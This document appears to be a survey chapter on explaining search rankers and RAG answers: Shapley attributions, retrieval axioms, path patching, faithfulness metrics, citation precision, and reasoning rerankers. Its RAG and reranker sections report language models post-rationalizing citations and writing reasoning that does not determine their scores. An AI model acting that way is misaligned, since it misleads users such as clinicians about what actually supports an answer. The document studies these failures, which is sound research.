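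Software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample because the number of feature subsets grows quickly, from eight with three features to more than a billion with 30. Standke and colleagues study a closely related problem, the contribution of each feature's weight to a ranking. They show that an efficient exact method exists when scores are weighted sums of reasonably small whole numbers and Kendall's tau measures the effect. They also show that exact calculation is intractable in general if the question is whether one candidate makes the top k, which a rejected applicant is likely to ask. Sampling still gives an approximate answer, and exact calculation stays practical for a tool with only a few features.

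Heuss and colleagues show why the size of an attribution matters with an example of two models that rank job candidates using the same features. One uses the candidate's university to adjust for different grading schemes. The other discriminates against graduates of one university and favours graduates of another. A method that only identifies the most important features would probably name the university and the minimum job requirements for both models. Attribution values can show that the biased model gives the university more weight than meeting the requirements. A recruiter would still need to check how the model uses the university, because a large attribution alone doesn't prove discrimination.

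Shapley values can also mislead people who want to know what to change. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example from credit scoring. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, so the first two factors get 2 each. A notice that lists two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Correcting either of the other two factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

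### Explaining a list with query words or retrieval axioms

Feature attributions suit a recruitment tool because its features have names. For a ranker that reads raw text, Singh and Anand instead explain the whole list. They add words to the query so that BM25 or a similar formula reproduces the ranker's order, as in their "afghan flag" example, and the hard part is choosing those words.

Their method treats the ranking as a set of preferences, such as "document 1 above document 2". It records how strongly each candidate word supports or opposes each preference, then looks for a set of words whose combined support is positive for as many preferences as possible. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Singh and Anand instead add one word at a time, always choosing the word that satisfies the most additional preferences.

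Adding a word can make the explanation worse. In one example, for the query "health hazards", the word "medicine" satisfies three preferences, but adding "handle" reduces the total to two. This can happen if the new word satisfies one more preference but reverses two that were already satisfied.

One version of the method needs only the ranker's order, not its scores, so it can explain a language model that writes out a ranked list. EXS cannot do this because it needs a score for every damaged copy. But the method assumes that each word acts independently, which is not true of a cross-encoder. Singh and Anand conclude that they can interpret complex rankers "with reasonable accuracy" under such simplifying assumptions.

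Other researchers explain rankings with axioms, which are rules that a good search formula should follow. Fang and colleagues developed the framework for formulas such as BM25. Saha and colleagues list a dozen of the best-known axioms, including these:

| Axiom | Which document it favours |
|---|---|
| TFC1 | the one with more occurrences of a query word |
| TFC3 | the one that matches more distinct query words |
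| TDC | the one that matches more discriminating query words |
| LNC1 | the shorter one, if the query words occur equally often |
| STMC1 | the one with words closer in meaning to the query words |
| TP | the one in which the query words are closer together |

If a lawyer asks why one judgment ranks above another, the system can list the axioms that favour each. An explanation might read, "Both contain all your search terms, but the terms are closer together in the first." This is short, the lawyer can check it by reading the two texts, and a search specialist would accept it as a reason.

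However, a ranking can satisfy an axiom by coincidence. The ranker may have placed the first judgment higher because of its date or a phrase in its title. Several axioms also apply only when other things are equal, and two real documents seldom have the same length and the same number of matching words. The axioms that favour the winner can therefore justify its position, but they don't show why the ranker put it there. To test a claim about proximity, a developer could move the search terms apart without changing anything else and see whether the judgment falls in the ranking.

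Another way to explain why one document ranks above another is to edit the query. Saha and colleagues describe a method by Xu and colleagues that replaces important query words until the lower document overtakes the higher one. If replacing "dose" with "price" would reverse two results, the user learns that "dose" was decisive. But the method doesn't limit the number of replacements, so the edited query may be about something else entirely.

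### Looking inside the ranker

Surrogates, Shapley values and axioms all treat the ranker as a black box. Probing, an older method, looks inside. It feeds the model's internal numbers to a small classifier and tests whether the classifier can predict some property, such as each word's part of speech. If it can, the numbers contain that information. Saha and colleagues warn that this does not establish whether or how the model uses the information to produce its output.

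Newer studies intervene in the model's computation. In path patching, researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect. They then repeat the second run, replacing the signal that one component sends to another with the corresponding signal from the first run. If the score changes, the connection between those components affects it.

*Pathway to Relevance* (2025) applies this method to a cross-encoder called ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2 and finds that it has learned something like BM25. Attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between words, do most of this computation. Some heads compute how often the document matches each query word, counting words with similar meanings as partial matches. As in BM25, each further match adds less than the one before, and document length affects the result. Other heads near the end of the network appear to add up the matches,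 giving more weight to rare query words.

This is much stronger evidence of how the ranker works than a list of words that reproduces its order. It also suggests a readable summary of the model as a version of BM25 that accounts for meaning. But it describes how the model scores documents in general, so a pharmacist would still need the numbers for passages A and B to find out why this model put B first.

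The result may not carry over to other rankers. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) points out that findings about a bi-encoder's attention heads do not apply to cross-encoders. MonoBERT, a well-known cross-encoder, behaves differently on topics outside its training data, and researchers suspect that larger models work differently from shallower ones.

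*Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) tests whether language models used as rerankers simply approximate BM25 with a better understanding of terms. It gives three models the same pools of documents, so that differences in the candidates can't explain differences in the rankings, and compares the results with BM25 and with random order. The models' rankings diverge from BM25's, and each model treats redundant documents differently. The models could still contain a BM25-like computation, because a ranker that also matches meanings would diverge from plain BM25 too. Settling the question would require studying the internals of the same models.

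### Three tests of an attribution

An attribution can be wrong in ways that its reader can't detect, so researchers test it against the model. Shanklin and colleagues set out three common measures. In each, *x* is the input and s(*x*) is the model's score:

- Infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])². I is a change to the input, and φ is the list of attributions. The measure compares the change in score that the attributions predict with the actual change, so lower is better.
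- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the selected features). If the explanation names the features that the model needed, keeping only those should preserve the score, so lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(everything except the selected features). If the named features mattered, removing them should make the score collapse, so higher is better.

In the pharmacist's tool, word match contributed 0.30 to passage B's score of 0.63, and source quality contributed 0.27. An explanation that names only word match has a sufficiency of 0.63 − 0.30 = 0.33 and a comprehensiveness of 0.63 − 0.33 = 0.30. One that names only source quality has a sufficiency of 0.36 and a comprehensiveness of 0.27. Word match is the better explanation on both measures because its sufficiency is lower and its comprehensiveness is higher.

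The same test can use the tau of the whole list instead of B's score, with features masked in all three passages. Removing word match then lowers tau from 1 to 0, a comprehensiveness of 1. Removing source quality lowers it from 1 to −1/3, a comprehensiveness of 4/3, so source quality is now the better explanation. Both results are correct, because one concerns B's score and the other concerns the order. A vendor that reports a faithfulness test for a ranker should therefore say which it tested.

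If a tool adds up its features to get a score, and removing a feature sets it to zero, the best explanation of a score by sufficiency is always also the best by comprehensiveness. The two measures then sum to the total score, so one rises when the other falls. Neural rankers combine features in more complicated ways, so the best explanation can differ between the two measures.

Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a constructed model that has four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three sets of attributions, and the sufficiency and comprehensiveness measures use the two highest-rated features from each:

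| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The first set perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, yet keeping only its top two features preserves just 1 of the 20 points. Feature 1 has a large effect when the other features are all present, but very little when only feature 2 is.

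This artificial example shows that "our explanations passed a faithfulness test" is an incomplete claim, though it does not show how often the measures disagree about real rankers. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures test different claims about the model. Sufficiency tests the claim "these words were enough for the high score", while comprehensiveness tests "without these words the score would have been low". They recommend that developers decide which claim they are making, given the explanation's purpose, before choosing a measure. A pharmacist who reads a list of highlighted words cannot tell which claim is meant unless the interface states it.

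All three tests also share a weakness with the surrogates. A document with half its words missing is unlike anything the ranker was trained on, so its score may fall partly because the text is broken.

The published evidence for rankers is thin. EXS offers evidence from one query. TRIVEA compares LIME's output with that of a second explanation method, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Singh and Anand measure how well their query words reproduce a ranking, which tests behaviour on one list. *Rank-LIME* (2022) describes a related measure, completeness, which is how badly a ranker does with only the features that the explanation leaves out. If those features alone still reproduce the order, the explanation has missed something. Saha and colleagues report that participants at a 2025 workshop on explainable search debated evaluation at length and generally acknowledged that the field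 had no definitive framework for it. Saha and colleagues consider this arguably the biggest problem for researchers in the area. These researchers also lack the shared test collections that search research has long relied on.

### When correlated features change places

Retraining a ranker can change its explanations even if it hardly changes the results. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that no ranking of correlated features by importance can have all three of the following properties:

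- It is faithful, so it matches the importance that each model gives the features.
- It is stable, so it stays the same when somebody retrains the model.
- It is complete, so it places every feature above or below every other.

Suppose a search company trains the same ranker twice with different random seeds. Query words that appear in a document's title usually appear in its text too, so the two features carry much the same information. The first model relies more on the title and the second more on the text, but both rank equally well. A complete list must put one feature above the other. If the list is also stable, it must use the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

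The proof assumes that retraining produces equally good models that order the features in opposite ways. If every retrained model relies more on the title, the proof doesn't rule out a faithful, stable and complete list. The proof also concerns a feature's overall importance in a model, such as its average effect over many inputs, and not its effect on one result. It is still possible to explain a single fixed model faithfully. The pharmacist's tool has known weights, and its Shapley values are exact for the tool as it stands.

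Caraker and colleagues, independent researchers, report that attributions were unstable on 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They also checked their theorems with Lean, a proof-checking program. This check can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that a particular search engine meets those assumptions. Their statement that ranking two correlated features is a "coin flip" applies to features that are interchangeable in training. Features with different strengths should swap ranks less often.

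One proposed remedy is to average the attributions of 25 or more separately trained models and report a tie when two features are interchangeable. A developer could use this average to learn which kinds of information matter for a task. It is less suitable for someone affected by a particular result, because it may not describe the model that produced that result. Under the GDPR, for example, a company has to explain the procedure it actually applied, so an average over 25 models, 24 of which it never used, might not be enough.

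### What experts and developers can do with weighted words

A professional searcher can use a list of weighted words to check how the ranker interpreted a query. If a patent examiner searches for "crane" and the top words are "wing", "nest" and "feather", the ranker has matched documents about birds, and the examiner can add "lifting" to the query. The list can also draw attention to a suspicious result. For example, accurate attributions could have exposed the words that the researchers had inserted into Helen Keaney's biography.

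The list is much less useful for judging whether a passage is right. Suppose a guideline says that patients with kidney disease should not take more than 5 mg of a drug. The chart might give high weights to "kidney", "5" and "mg", but it could look almost the same for a passage that recommends at least 5 mg. The pharmacist still has to read the sentence, and the weighted words can at best show which sentence to read first. When Singh and Anand presented EXS, they left it to future work to find out whether such charts would change how people search in medicine and law.

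Developers can do more, because they can change the ranker and compare many queries. Singh and Anand mention that an explanation might show that a ranker depends on copyright notices, which a developer could then delete from the training data. A developer can also compare two models that perform equally well, as in the recruitment example, and choose the one that relies on acceptable features. An error in one explanation matters less to a developer, who can remove the suspect words, rerun the ranker on a thousand queries and measure the result.

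Auditors often have only the published ranking and some of the data. *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses* (Yan, Shetiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for weights, and for hidden bonuses given to groups of candidates, that reproduce a ranking exactly. In the paper's example, a university ranks eight applicants by two test scores and secretly adds points for those from underprivileged backgrounds. One applicant with scores of 6.0 and 3.2 ranks above another with 6.9 and 4.2. No formula that rewards both scores can produce that order, so an auditor can be sure that something else affected it.

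The formula in the example is twice the first score plus the second, with a bonus of 5 for the underprivileged group. It reproduces the ranking, but so would any bonus between 3.7 and 5.5 with the same weights. The auditor can therefore show that a bonus would account for the order, and can estimate its size, but can't recover the exact figure. Yan and colleagues suggest that if no formula fits when everyone in a group gets the same bonus, this is evidence that the university broke a rule requiring equal treatment within groups. That inference holds only if the university used a weighted sum. A neural ranker could give no one a bonus and still produce a list that no such formula fits.

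## Since 2021: cited sources as the justification of an answer

Many search tools now show the user a written answer instead of a ranked list. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection, ranks the passages it finds by relevance score, and gives the top ones to a language model, which writes the answer. Numbered citations link sentences in the answer to their sources. The user sees only the few ranked passages that the answer cites.

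The organisers of a 2025 evaluation at TREC, a long-running series of search experiments supported by the US standards agency NIST, provided a ranked list of passages. They merged two searches that each retrieved 1,000 passages, had a language model rerank the results, and kept the top 100 (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). Participants' systems then wrote answers of up to 400 words. A sample answer about sport and society cites seven passages, which a reader can open, but the reader can't see what the system ranked below them.

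A citation serves as a justification for a statement. Whether it also shows where the statement came from is a separate question.

### Ranking answers by their justifications

Before language models wrote cited answers, some researchers made the justification part of the ranking. *Framing QA as Building and Ranking Intersentence Answer Justifications* (Jansen, Sharp and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for answering multiple-choice questions from elementary school science exams. One question asks which organism is a producer: a frog, a mushroom, grass or a lizard. The system first picks out the important words, giving "producer" a weight of 0.92 and "organism" 0.08. It then combines sentences from study guides, dictionaries and other texts into possible arguments for each option. For grass, it joins a sentence describing grass as a green, leafy plant to a definition of a producer as an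 organism that makes its own food, usually a green plant.

Each option typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of such combinations. The system quickly filters them, then scores the rest on relevance and on how well their sentences connect. It chooses the option with the highest-scoring justification. The researchers had only the right answers to train it on, with no examples of good justifications, so they trained it to score the best justification for the right option above the best one for a wrong option. Accuracy fell from 43 to 35 per cent when they averaged the scores of all an option's justifications instead of using the highest.

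The best version, which also used ordinary text search, answered 44 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly. The version without text search answered 43 per cent correctly, and two of the researchers rated its top six justifications for each right answer. At least one justification was good for 57 per cent of these answers, compared with 45 per cent for a system that used only text search. The version without text search therefore gave both a right answer and a good justification for only about 24 per cent of all questions. For 23 per cent of its right answers, none of the six justifications addressed the reasoning that the question required.

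The highest-scoring justification determined the answer, so it was part of the system's reasoning, whereas Watson combined many scores and could show a passage that had contributed little to the result. But the good justification might rank fourth of the six, and then the argument that convinces a reader is not the one that decided the answer. In *Tell Me Why*, Sharp, Surdeanu and colleagues (2017) also trained a system to choose justifications using only correct answers as supervision. They reported gains over text search of 9 per cent in highly relevant justifications and 6 per cent in correct answers.

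### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

A language model can often answer a question from what it learned in training, without using any of the passages it receives. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish three ways of adding citations to its answer:

- The model answers without any documents, and the system then searches for passages that support the answer.
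- The model reads retrieved documents and writes an answer without citations, which the system adds through a second, separate search.
- The model reads the documents and writes the citations along with the answer.

With the first method, the cited passage can't have influenced the answer, because the system found it only after the model had finished writing. With the second, the model may have used some of the documents, but the later search doesn't record which. Wallat and colleagues call the citations from both methods "unfaithful to the model by design". The third method can produce faithful citations but doesn't guarantee them.

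Citations added after an answer is generated are still useful for checking it. They resemble the arguments of Kühn and Birk's lathe tool, which could justify a plan without information about how it was made. If a search finds no passages that support a statement, the system can warn the user or remove the statement.

Deep-research systems, which run many searches and write long reports, add further steps between a source and the sentence that cites it. The annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describe a system of software agents consisting of a planner, several researchers and a writer. Each researcher writes a one-page note with its own numbered sources. The writer works from these notes, the plan and a list of source addresses. A wrong date could therefore enter the report when a researcher summarises a page or the writer summarises the note. The writer could also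 attach the wrong source, because source 2 in one note may be a different page from source 2 in another.

### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the sentences they accompany, and citation recall is the share of the answer's sentences that have such support. In the TREC evaluation, a citation scores 1 if the source supports the whole sentence, 0.5 if it supports part of it, and 0 if it supports none of it. Precision is the total score divided by the number of citations, and recall is the same total divided by the number of sentences.

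Suppose the hospital pharmacist receives an answer of four sentences. The sources are passage B, the national guideline, and passage C, the conference abstract:

| Sentence | Source | What the source contains | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults take 10 mg a day. | B | the same dose | 1 |
| Patients with kidney disease take at most 5 mg, in the morning. | B | the 5 mg limit, but no time of day | 0.5 |
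| The drug is safe in pregnancy. | C | nothing about pregnancy | 0 |
| Patients should avoid grapefruit. | none | | 0 |

The total is 1.5, so precision is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 and recall is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. If the system deletes the citation for the sentence about pregnancy, precision rises to 0.75 although the answer is no better supported, and recall stays at 0.375. Deleting the last two sentences raises both figures to 0.75. An answer with only the first sentence would score 1 on both measures but would omit the dose limit for patients with kidney disease. Neither measure accounts for omissions, so evaluators have to measure completeness separately.

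Half marks also don't show which part of a claim is unsupported. The guideline in this example supports everything in the claim except the time of day. If it had instead failed to support the 5 mg limit, the citation would have received the same score, but the error could harm a patient.

### Whether the cited passage caused the answer

Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation as one whose source is among the retrieved documents, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model is asked for Germany's capital, answers "Berlin", and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The citation is correct, but it is not faithful if the model generated the answer from its training and then found a document that matched, which they call post-rationalization. The answer looks the same whether or not the model used the document.

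They looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' queries, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage, and ran the model again. A bare phrase is no reason to cite a passage, so they treated a citation of the altered passage as a sign that the model was matching words.

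The model cited the altered passage in 12 per cent of cases when the passage was random, 57 per cent when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent when the model had cited it for something else. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the 57 per cent figure as a finding about the citations of current systems. But the figure comes from one model and from passages that the researchers had altered, so it is not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

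*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

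They also measured how often the model would have cited the altered passage without the added words. In their main test, this rate is zero because they added words only to passages that the model had not cited for the claim, and the model gives its original output when the words are removed. The citation moved for 14.0 per cent of claims from Natural Questions, 14.8 per cent from HAGRID and 9.1 per cent from QAMPARI, three question sets based on Wikipedia. Together, that is 145 of 1,123 claims, or about one in eight. On RAGTruth, which uses web pages, the citation moved for only 2.9 per cent of claims.

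In a second test, Khan and Bhuyan added words to passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. On Natural Questions, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in 58 of 69 answers, or 84 per cent. It had cited the same passage in all 69 answers before the change, so the 84 per cent is not evidence that the added words attracted citations. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the rate was 9 in 69, or 13 per cent.

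The lower rates don't show that newer models cite more faithfully than Command R+, because the studies used different models and chose the added words differently. Wallat and colleagues also counted only cases in which the original statement reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all cases.

The results also don't show that one in eight ordinary citations is unfaithful, since passages don't normally contain words copied from the model's own answer. A model could also pass the test while answering entirely from memory, if it always cited a passage that agreed with its answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that moves its citation to the altered passage might be following instructions, since it was told to answer only from the passages and the altered one does contain the claim's words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

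They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. The rewards had never depended on whether the agents cited the right passage. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model by a detectable amount, and one did 3.0 percentage points worse on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so smaller improvements remain possible. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although they had been trained to run their own searches.

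A more direct test removes the cited document. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives a formula for its effect:

effect of document *d* on claim *c* = Pr(*c* with *d* present) − Pr(*c* with *d* removed)

Suppose the model gives the 5 mg limit in 95 of 100 runs with the guideline and in 90 of 100 without it. The guideline's effect is only 0.05 because the model can usually produce the limit without it. The model may still have used the guideline when it had it. If another passage contains the same limit, removing only one of them may change nothing, just as deleting either "strike" or "walkout" hardly changed the news report's score in the earlier example.

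Wallat and colleagues also suggest altering the relevant information. If a tester changes 5 mg to 4 mg in the guideline and the model cites the guideline but still answers 5 mg, the guideline did not determine the number. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which studies how citations arise inside a model, still calls the faithfulness of citations an unverified assumption.

A pharmacist who opens the guideline and finds the limit there has good reason to accept it, whatever caused the model to write it. The cause matters more when the source is hard to check, and Wallat and colleagues give legal and medical documents as examples. It also matters to the hospital that maintains the system, because if the model answers from what it learned in training, replacing an old guideline with a new one may not change its answers.

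### How often citations support their claims

At TREC 2025, NIST assessors judged whether each sentence of an answer was supported by the first document it cited, and only the first, so later citations did not affect the score. They did this for 17 questions, each a few sentences long. The best system had a weighted precision of 0.84, but only 15 of more than 50 entries had a weighted recall above 0.5.

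The assessors also measured, for 22 questions, how many of the essential facts each answer contained. These are two of the best-supported entries and the two most complete ones:

| Entry | Weighted citation precision | Share of essential facts included |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.39 |

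The best-supported answers omitted 94 per cent of the essential facts. A professional who chose a system by its citation precision alone could therefore choose one that gives little information. The most complete answers contained many sentences that their first source did not fully support, so readers would have to check much more.

Many evaluations replace human assessors with a language model, which can change the figures substantially. When GPT-OSS 120B judged the same TREC answers, the precision of no-llm-refined rose from 0.84 to 0.95, and that of Kun-Third rose from 0.36 to 0.50. Upadhyay and colleagues found that the model ranked the systems much as the assessors did. It can therefore help developers compare systems, but its scores would overstate to users how many citations support the answers.

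The gap was wider in another TREC evaluation, in which systems wrote reports from news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, counted a sentence as supported only if every document it cited fully supported it. On reports of up to 2,000 characters, the best entry scored 0.64 with mostly human judgments and 0.93 with an automatic judge. Part of this gap may come from an error in assigning the work. Assessors made only 17,071 of the 25,032 judgments as a result, and a language model that rarely accepted a citation made the rest.

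Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems that include reasonable checks, but the automatic scores fit that conclusion better than the human ones. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) removed citations that failed an automatic check, which raised its system's automatic support score in the news evaluation from 0.83 to 0.99. In the other TREC evaluation, where people judged the citations, the precision of its methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The two evaluations used different questions and documents, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the filter worked much like the automatic judge, so the 0.99 partly measures how well two similar checks agree.

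Results for deep-research reports also depend on the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two sets of 100 tasks. On the first, a 2025 benchmark of doctoral-level research tasks, the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 78 per cent (OpenAI Deep Research) to 94 per cent (Claude with search). The second, DRACO, takes its tasks from real use of the search service Perplexity in ten fields. The best system reached 65 per cent for citation quality and 68 per cent for factual accuracy. DRACO's scoring criteria carry the heaviest penalties in medicine and law. These penalties reflect how serious the graders consider mistakes in those fields and don't measure how often medical answers cite the wrong source.

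*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which examines investment reports, found that readers could not verify 10 to 20 per cent of claims from their citations. One report stated that the British competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the authority's page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Another correctly gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion, but cited a page that apparently never existed. A link checker would catch the missing page but not the wrong date, which is the error that would mislead an investor.

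### What an expert can check

A citation lets an expert compare a statement with its source. The pharmacist can confirm the dose, see which patients the guideline covers, and notice that it doesn't mention the time of day. She can do this with her own knowledge of medicine, without knowing how the ranker works. But the citation has to lead to a particular passage, because a link to a 200-page guideline leaves most of the searching to her.

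An answer with several citations may also rest on less evidence than it appears to. Khan and Bhuyan found that for 186 of their 499 questions from Natural Questions, all five retrieved passages came from a single document. An answer that cited three of those passages could appear to have three independent sources.

Citations don't explain why other sources are missing. The pharmacist's tool ranked the passages B, A, C. Suppose the tool gives the model only the top two passages, and C reports liver damage in patients who took 10 mg a day. The model recommends 10 mg and correctly cites B. Citation precision and recall are both 1, but the pharmacist can't tell from the answer that C exists.

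C could also be missing because the first search did not find it, or because the model received it and left it out. The pharmacist could rephrase the question if the search missed C, look further down the ranking if C fell below the cut-off, or ask about C directly if the model left it out. But the finished answer looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, she would need to see the ranked list of passages, with marks for those the model received and those it cited. To learn why C ranked below B, she would also need a pairwise explanation.

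*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that deep-research systems should link every key claim to specific evidence and show contradictions between sources instead of leaving them out. That would help the pharmacist if B and C both reached the model. If the ranking had already excluded C, the model could not show the contradiction.

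## Since 2023: rankers that write out their reasoning

Some language models write a paragraph about each passage, or about the whole list, before giving a score or an order. This text seems to explain to the pharmacist why passage C ranked below passage B, which a citation doesn't do. The explanations in earlier chapters mostly came from a separate tool or after the ranking was finished. Reasoning text comes before the ranking, so it could be part of the line of reasoning as well as the line of explanation. Whether it is depends on how the model uses its own text, and developers train these models to produce good rankings rather than good explanations.

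### One passage at a time or a whole list

In pointwise ranking, the model judges one passage at a time. The system takes the raw values, called logits, that the model gives to "true" and "false" as its next word, and computes

relevance score = e^z(true) / (e^z(true) + e^z(false)).

If the two logits are 2 and 1, the score is 0.73. The system can score many passages at once, but the model can't compare them. A reasoning reranker writes its text first and then uses the same formula, so the logits can depend on that text.

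In listwise ranking, the model orders a batch of passages, so it can compare them directly. *REARANK* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a listwise reranker of the same name that orders 100 passages in about ten calls to the model. In a third method, called setwise, the model picks the best passage from a small set and repeats this step to build a list.

### Training a model to write before it ranks

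One way to train a reasoning reranker is to have it copy a stronger model. For *Rank1*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) collected 635,264 judgments by the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on queries and passages from Microsoft's MS MARCO collection. They kept 386,336 and trained smaller models to reproduce both the reasoning text and the verdict.

In one example, the query is whether snow leopards change colour, and the passage describes their base colour as one that "varies" from grey to tan. DeepSeek-R1's text discusses whether "varies" means that a single animal changes colour, and ends with the conclusion that the word probably describes differences between animals. The verdict is "false". This is a good reason, but Weller and colleagues filtered the examples by their verdicts, mainly by discarding those that disagreed with the expected label, so an example with the right verdict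 and a bad reason could have stayed in the training data.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need text for the model to copy. The model writes several outputs for the same question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *Rank-R1* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used only relevance labels and, on familiar datasets, matched ordinary fine-tuning with 18 per cent of the training data that fine-tuning used. According to Zhang and colleagues, Rank-R1's reward depends only on whether the model picks the right passage from a set. *ERank* (2025) combines the two approaches by fine-tuning a pointwise reranker to reason, then rewarding it for the quality of the whole list.

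REARANK's developers needed only 179 questions with human relevance grades, because they drew many different sets of 20 passages for each question. The reward is

reward = 0.8 × improvement + 0.1 × tags + 0.1 × list format

improvement = (N of the new order − N of the initial order) / (N of the best order − N of the initial order).

N stands for NDCG@10, a common measure of ranking quality. It divides each passage's grade by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results for the first ten positions, and divides that total by the total for an ideal order.

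Suppose human assessors grade the pharmacist's passages 3 for B, 1 for A and 0 for C:

| Order | Sum | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: A, B, C | 1 + 3/1.585 + 0 = 2.89 | 0.80 |
| Model's: B, C, A | 3 + 0 + 1/2 = 3.50 | 0.96 |
| Best: B, A, C | 3 + 1/1.585 + 0 = 3.63 | 1 |

The model's order achieves 82 per cent of the possible improvement. If the output has the right tags and list format, the reward is 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 = 0.86.

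The model would receive the same 0.86 whether it wrote that B comes from a national guideline, which is true, or that B is the newest passage, which is false. The reward does not measure whether the text matches the passages or whether the stated reasons determined the order. Training may still encourage accurate descriptions if they help the model order the passages well, but it does not discourage false statements that leave the order unchanged.

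Training changed how REARANK writes. For a question about why insects fly towards light, the trained model listed keywords for each passage and marked a repeated passage as the same as an earlier one. However, Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between the length of the text and the quality of the ranking when they reranked the passages for biology questions 50 times each.

### A "somewhat relevant" passage that scored 0.999

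*Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) includes the text that a reasoning reranker wrote for the query "how to help a jammed finger". The passage being ranked compares jammed fingers with broken ones and mentions that a splint may help both. The reranker's text lists the splint as a treatment, but also lists icing, elevation and when to see a doctor as missing from the passage. It describes the passage as "somewhat relevant", then says that the passage has to be relevant, not complete, and ends, "Therefore, the answer is true." The score read from this verdict was 0.999, while a matching reranker that wrote no text gave the passage 0.374.

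A person reading the text would understand the passage's weakness, but that weakness hardly affected the score. The model could answer only "true" or "false", and once it had concluded "true" in the text, it was almost certain to repeat that answer.

To find out how such text affects rankings in general, Jedidi and colleagues compared three rerankers:

- The standard reranker learned from Rank1's queries, passages and verdicts, without the reasoning text.
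- The reasoning reranker learned from the same data with the text included.
- The third was the reasoning reranker with its reasoning switched off. The researchers filled in the text themselves with a sentence saying that it had finished thinking, so the model went straight to its verdict.

They built all three from Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. These are the average NDCG@10 scores, out of 100, on MS MARCO and on BRIGHT, a collection of queries that are meant to require reasoning:

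| Model size and test | Standard | Reasoning | Reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, MS MARCO | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion, MS MARCO | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| 7 billion, MS MARCO | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, BRIGHT | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| 3 billion, BRIGHT | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| 7 billion, BRIGHT | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

The standard reranker had the best average in every row. Switching off the reasoning improved the rankings on MS MARCO at all three model sizes, and by 3 points on BRIGHT for the largest model. The smallest model lost 4 points on BRIGHT without its written reasoning, so its rankings there did depend on that reasoning.

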